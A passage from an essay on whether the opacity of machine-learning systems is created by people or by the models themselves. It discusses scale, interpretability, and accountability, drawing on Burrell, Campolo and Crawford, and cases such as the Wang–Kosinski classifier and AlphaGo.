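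Large systems become hard to follow even if nobody hides anything. Ten components form 45 pairs that might interact badly, and 100 components form 4,950. Christin counts size as a separate source of opacity and cites a report that Google's internet services run on more than two billion lines of code. People wrote those lines and could in principle read any of them. They created this opacity by building such a large system, but they could not remove it by being more curious.

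Researchers who build models assemble them from parts too. Engdahl (2025) calls part of this work "pipeline welding", which means joining separate computational components into a model that runs. The term comes from *Pixels and Weights*, a dissertation based on fieldwork in computer vision laboratories. According to Engdahl, the models become "epistemically opaque yet meaningful" as researchers interpret them together. This description is useful because it recognizes that a group can develop a shared, practical sense of what a model does even when nobody in the group can trace how it produced an output. That shared sense may still be wrong, as it could have been among the analysts who worked with DeepNetwork's churn model.

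### What remains when everyone asks

Burrell's opacity of scale is the main objection to the claim that people create opacity. If the supplier published the weights, the staff were highly trained, the team recorded every decision, and nobody took an output for granted, much of the opacity described so far would disappear. But a network with billions of weights would be just as hard to trace.

Researchers at AI laboratories already come close to these conditions, since they have the weights and the skill and are paid to ask questions. Gao and colleagues nevertheless found that even a small network built to be readable was slow to trace. Trading firms also have a strong motive to understand their systems, because they can lose money on them. Yet the University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026) describes firms' machine-learning systems as increasingly opaque "even to their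 designers". The piece announces a book by Christian Borch based on more than 200 interviews.

Even if such a network is opaque only in relation to human minds, as a defender of the social view could reply, it doesn't follow that people produce the opacity. Burrell herself described such a relation, a mismatch between the mathematics of these models and reasoning on a human scale. Similarly, a sound at 40,000 hertz is inaudible only to creatures with ears like ours, but we can't hear it by changing our attitude or reorganising our work. We can build an instrument that detects it. Interpretability research may eventually do something similar for neural networks, which would make this kind of opacity temporary.

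A better reply is that people choose to use these models in the first place. An organisation that buys a black box when a readable model would do as well has created opacity it could have avoided. Rudin's rules for predicting arrests were one such readable model. This reply is weaker for language models, because no readable model can do the same work. The organisation must either accept the opacity or do without the model, and it is responsible for that decision even though its habits did not make the network hard to trace.

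The evidence therefore supports the claims that people decide how much opacity matters and that they distribute it, but only partly supports the claim that they create it. People create opacity when they keep secrets, leave choices unrecorded, build systems too large to survey or choose a black box they do not need. None of these studies shows that people create the difficulty of tracing a large trained network, except in the sense that somebody decided to build one. Most of the studies could hardly have shown this, because they did not try to trace a network. Christin's strategies are meant to work without opening the algorithm, and Yrivarren spent months watching people negotiate around a network. Such fieldwork can show what people add to a model's opacity, but it can't rule out that the model contributes to it too.

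An organisation could estimate how much of a system's opacity comes from the model and how much from people by keeping the model the same and changing what people have access to. It might give 100 of the system's past errors to two similar teams. One would get only the inputs and outputs, while the other would also get the records, the code and a chance to question the developers. If the first team correctly identified the cause of 20 errors and the second identified 65, better access would account for the difference of 45. The remaining 35 would be a rough upper limit on the errors that can't be explained because of the model itself, since the second team might still explain some of them with more time or better records.

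### Mystery as an excuse

Where opacity comes from also affects who has to answer for it. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) argue that talk of mystery protects the people who build AI systems. They quote leading researchers who compared deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to magic or alchemy, some of them as a criticism. Campolo and Crawford are most concerned about such talk when it accompanies claims of superhuman accuracy. The claimed accuracy is a reason to use a system on people, and the mystery lets its makers say they could not have known if it does harm.

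One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who trained a classifier to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. It was right for 81 per cent of the men, while human judges were right for 61 per cent. Wang and Kosinski could not fully explain the result, and suggested that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can interpret. Campolo and Crawford object that an accuracy figure had taken the place of a causal explanation. Sullivan's example of such a classifier supports their objection, because it relied heavily on makeup and hairstyle.

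Campolo and Crawford's treatment of AlphaGo is less complete. In a match against the champion Lee Sedol, the program made a move so unexpected that a reporter wrote of "moments of genius". Campolo and Crawford reply that the program was carrying out mathematical optimisation on a scale far beyond human play, after training on a massive set of earlier games. This is a good answer to talk of genius, but it describes how the program came to play well and does not explain why it chose that move over the alternatives. Developers can give a sober account of how they built a model and still be unable to explain one of its outputs.

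Calling opacity social can also give suppliers an excuse. If everyone helps to produce it, a supplier can tell customers that they should have asked better questions or trained their staff. Responsibility moved in this direction in the Finnish welfare project. Seaver's version of the social view makes the excuse harder to use, because it traces opacity to the particular people who chose the data and decided which errors to accept. Campolo and Crawford do not reject the social view either. They write that interpretability is not simply a property of a model and depends on deep knowledge of the setting where people use it.

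Developers can account for much of how they built and tested a system without explaining the model's weights. They can say which data they used, who labelled them, which groups of people they tested the system on, what faults they found and who approved the release. Suppose that photo software gives an animal label to one in every 1,000 pictures of people with dark skin. A team that tests it on 3,000 such pictures before release has a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once. A team that never runs this test can't blame the network's opacity for not knowing about the error.
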